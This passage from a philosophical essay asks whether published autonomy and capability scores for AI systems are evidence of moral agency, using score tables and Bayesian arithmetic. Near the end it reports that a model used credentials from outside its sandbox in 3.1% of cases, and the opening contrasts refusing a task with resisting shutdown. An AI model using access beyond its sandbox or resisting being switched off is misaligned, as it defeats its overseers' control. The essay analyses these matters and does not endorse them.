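The conflict is smaller if we separate refusing to do something from resisting being stopped. A conscientious objector may refuse to fire a gun but go to prison without a struggle. Similarly, an agent could refuse to alter the log and still let the supervisor switch it off.

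An agent might have a moral reason to accept correction. A newly qualified surgeon who believes she is right may still hand over the scalpel when a senior colleague tells her to, because she knows that her judgement is unproven and that a mistake would harm the patient. But engineers could also train an agent to give way whatever the circumstances. It would hand over the scalpel just as promptly and get the same score for corrigibility, even though it would not be acting out of concern for the patient.

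## Four scored systems read as moral agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four real systems on their scales: AlphaGo, the Go program; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and a Waymo driverless taxi. We can therefore test the colleague's inference on published scores. All four systems are now historical, and the taxi's scores describe it as it was in 2025. Their age doesn't affect the test, because if a high score is evidence of moral agency now, it was evidence then too.

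| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets A.3 for autonomy because it chose its moves without oversight but needed people to start and end its games and deal with technical faults. Its efficacy is only E.1 because it could change nothing except the position on a simulated board. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a lower grade for autonomy because a person had to begin each task and check the answer. Claude could carry out long sequences of actions and coordinate several objectives. The self-driving taxi handles traffic by itself, though it may ask a human for help in unusual cases, and it balances safety, speed and the passenger's comfort. It gets only G.2 for generality because it only drives.

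Some of these grades are debatable. A.4 is for a system that does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and it seems to fit AlphaGo at least as well as A.3, since AlphaGo never consulted anyone about a move. Someone who thought one taxi has only a minor impact on its surroundings would give it E.3 instead of E.4.

### Adding up the scores

The colleague could most easily look for the most likely moral agent by adding up each system's scores, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never do. The totals are 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude and 14 for Waymo, so by this method the driverless car is the most likely moral agent of the four.

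That is hard to believe. We have no reason to think the car has any concept of wrongdoing, even though it brakes for a child in the road, as a decent driver would. It would presumably take a passenger to a burglary as readily as anywhere else. Claude at least learned from text in which people explain why burglary is wrong. This doesn't make Claude a moral agent, but it's a better reason for putting Claude first than anything in the car's profile.

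Waymo's car leads because of autonomy and efficacy, which account for 8 of its 14 points but only 6 of Claude's 13. On goal complexity and generality alone, Claude scores 7, Waymo and ChatGPT-3.5 each score 6, and AlphaGo scores 3. That order is more plausible, but if the colleague drops two dimensions because he dislikes the result, he is correcting the scores to fit his own opinion about which systems are moral agents, and the scores then add nothing to that opinion.

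### Relabelling the levels

Even if everyone agreed on the dimensions, the totals would still be problematic because the levels are only ordinal. In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, Lewis (2026) points out that it would be absurd to call someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

We can renumber ordinal levels as long as we keep their order. Suppose we number the generality levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 instead of 0 to 5. The larger jump in the middle is defensible, since going from board games to a mixture of language and logic may well be a bigger step than going from one board game to several.

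| System | Total with levels 0 to 5 | Total with generality relabelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 7 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 13 | 15 |
| Waymo | 14 | 14 |

Claude is now ahead of Waymo, although neither system has changed and each still meets the same definitions as before.

Waymo is one level above Claude on both autonomy and efficacy, Claude is one level above Waymo on generality, and they tie on goal complexity. If every step is worth one point, Waymo's total is one point higher. The new labels make Claude's step on generality worth three points, which reverses the ranking. We can do the same with any two systems that each score higher than the other on some dimension, by increasing the value of a step that favors the lower-ranked system.

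### Rankings that survive relabelling

Relabelling can't reverse the order of two systems if one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on at least one. Dung uses this condition to say when one system has higher agency than another. He wrote it for his five dimensions, but we can apply it to these four.

The scores rank only three of the six pairs. Claude has a higher profile than AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo has a higher profile than AlphaGo. ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo can't be ranked, because AlphaGo has more autonomy and less of everything else. Waymo can't be ranked against ChatGPT-3.5 or Claude, because both language models are more general. So even if more agency meant more moral agency, these scores would not show which system has the most.

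Dung accepts this, since his account doesn't assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. The colleague could accept it too, and rely on the three pairs that the rule does rank. Lewis thinks the order given by a measurement can often carry over to the thing we care about, provided the two are positively correlated. But the colleague is still trying to establish that governance scores are positively correlated with moral agency. Until that is established, Waymo's higher profile doesn't show that it is closer to moral agency than AlphaGo.

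The order on a single dimension can also depend on whose definition we use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo for efficacy because a chatbot can influence what real people think and do. Dung holds that a language model that only produces text lacks even minimal efficacy, because a human has to take all the actions. He grants a little efficacy to a program that plays a video game, so by his definition AlphaGo would presumably rank higher than ChatGPT-3.5.

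### An agent from late 2026

The colleague may want a stronger candidate than four old systems. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel haven't graded it, so the scores below are the author's own, based on their definitions. The scores are for Fable 5.2 working on a large software project without anyone approving each step.

| Dimension | Author's own score | Main reason | Why someone might disagree |
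| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 4 | Can do a whole project alone | A cautious user could demand approval for every step |
| Efficacy | 3 | Makes lasting changes, but mostly to software | The matrix has no row for direct digital actions |
| Goal complexity | 4 | Balances and sequences very many subgoals | It can also interpret vague goals, which is part of level 5 |
| Generality | 4 | Works in most kinds of cognitive task | It still fails many of the tasks it attempts |

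The best evidence for the first and third scores is an experiment described in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), a Chinese news article. Anthropic's engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. It spent eight days directing more than 1,000 subagents (AI agents that each take on part of a job) as they wrote, tested and reviewed the code. The finished system starts up on a laptop and has its own login screen and installer.

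This falls well short of GC.5 because the engineers chose the goal. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, advertises that the model can work on ambiguous problems for days, which covers only the part of GC.5 about interpreting vague goals.

Generality is the hardest score to settle. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models, which are one underlying system with different safeguards, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics. They also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. That range supports G.4. But Fable 5.2 scored only 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, so someone who takes "successfully" to mean "most of the time" could reasonably give it G.3. G.5 is too high on any reading. Newsroom America reports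 that METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, who found none of them useful.

These scores give Fable 5.2 a total of 15, one more than the Waymo taxi. By Dung's rule it has a higher profile than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it can't be ranked against the taxi, which has more efficacy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's description of physical robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap under the model's control. These are minor effects in a physical environment, so they rate E.3. If a company let the model run a warehouse full of robots, its efficacy would rise to E.4. It would then rank above the taxi, because it would equal it on three dimensions and beat it on generality. It would be very strange if connecting Fable 5.2 to warehouse robots were enough to make it more of a moral agent than a taxi.

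The scores also don't reflect most of what has changed since 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had GC.4 for coordinating a few objectives in a browser, and Fable 5.2 gets the same grade for directing a thousand subagents. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for its immediate predecessor. That is a big improvement in skill, but it is no reason to think the model's moral agency more than doubled.

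### How much a high grade should change our minds

If high scores are only correlated with moral agency, their strength as evidence depends on what percentage of moral agents reach a given grade and what percentage of other systems do.

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Imagine 2,000 AI systems, of which 100, or 5%, are moral agents. Suppose 80% of the moral agents and 40% of the others reach A.4. Then 80 moral agents and 760 other systems have the grade. If all we know about a system is that it has A.4, the probability that it is a moral agent is 80 out of 840, or about 9.5%. The grade is evidence of moral agency because it nearly doubles the probability, but the system is still very unlikely to be a moral agent.

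Now suppose 95% of the moral agents and 90% of the others reach the grade. Then 95 moral agents and 1,710 other systems reach it, so the probability that a system with the grade is a moral agent is 95 out of 1,805, or about 5.3%. The grade now provides almost no evidence of moral agency, even though more moral agents reach it than before.

In general, if *p* is the probability before we see the grade, *a* is the share of moral agents that reach it and *b* is the share of other systems that reach it, then

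probability after a high grade = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The ratio of *a* to *b*, which was 2 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second, determines how much the grade changes the colleague's estimate. To get from 5% to an even chance, the colleague would need a ratio of 19. This means that even if every moral agent reached the grade, no more than about one in 19 of the other systems could reach it.

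He might try to get there by combining the four dimensions. If a high grade on each one had a ratio of 2, four high grades would have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and the probability would rise from 5% to about 46%. But he can multiply the ratios only if a high grade on one dimension doesn't make a high grade on another more likely, both among moral agents and among other systems. That is doubtful, since a more capable model will usually plan better and work in more domains. If the four grades always rose and fell together, the other three would add nothing to the first, and the probability would stay at 9.5%.

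The second set of numbers is probably the better guide to where AI is heading. Companies want agents that can work for days without help, because customers will pay for them. As companies get better at building such agents, more systems will reach the high grades whether or not they are moral agents, so *b* will rise. Similarly, once universities reward volunteering, an admissions officer learns much less about an applicant's kindness from it, because ambitious teenagers volunteer as well as kind ones.

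The colleague could object that companies also train their models to behave well, so the same systems might be gaining moral competence along with skill. If so, 5% might be too low a starting point for new systems. But he would be raising it because of the moral training and its results, which he can examine directly. Among systems with the same moral training, a high autonomy grade might still give him no further evidence.

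### A fifth column

Suppose we add a column that grades responsiveness to moral reasons from 0 to 5. Nobody has graded these systems on such a scale, so the scores and any conclusions drawn from them are the author's guesses.

| System | Total of the four original scores | Responsiveness to moral reasons (guess) | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
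| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Waymo | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 15 | 2 | 17 |

AlphaGo would have played the same move even if its opponent had been having a heart attack. The taxi gets 1 because it responds to a few morally relevant facts that its engineers prepared it for, such as a person in the road, though it may respond to her only as an obstacle. ChatGPT-3.5 refused some harmful requests but had hardly any actions to grade. The two Claude models can take moral considerations into account in many more kinds of work. They get no more than 2 because leading models' choices changed so much with the wording in the tests by Libert and colleagues.

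Fable 5.2 might deserve a higher grade than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the published evidence doesn't settle it. Anthropic says that on long jobs the model flags results it can't reproduce. 余 reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials from outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in, at a rate of 3.1%, which is lower than the previous version's rate. Both are good signs for users, but an agent could behave this way either because doing so matters to other people or because training penalised the alternatives. A higher grade would require evidence that it also shows restraint in cases the training didn't cover.

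Simply adding the new column to the others changes very little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet now ties with the taxi, but relabelling a scale could undo that. Dung's rule still can't rank the two, because each already scores higher than the other in at least one column, and adding another column can't change that.

Adding the scores also lets high scores elsewhere make up for a complete lack of responsiveness. A system with 5 in all four original columns and 0 for responsiveness would total 20, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would total only 18 even with a perfect 5 for responsiveness. If responsiveness is necessary for responsible agency, as Semler thinks, we should treat the new column as a requirement and not as a source of extra points. If the requirement were level 3, the colleague could tell from the new column alone that none of the five systems meets it.

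The new column could also be much stronger evidence than the old ones. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 80% of the 100 moral agents reach level 4 for responsiveness but only 4% of the 1,900 other systems do. (Some moral agents would fall short of it, because people can know what is right and ignore it.) Level 4 would then include 80 moral agents and 76 others, so a system there has about a 51% chance of being a moral agent.

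Reaching level 4 would stay that informative only while few systems reached it without being moral agents. If companies started training models to pass the test, and 95% of moral agents and 60% of other systems reached level 4, the probability that a system at that level was a moral agent would fall to about 7.7%. Testers could slow this down by writing new cases for each test and keeping them secret, so that companies couldn't train their models on the answers.
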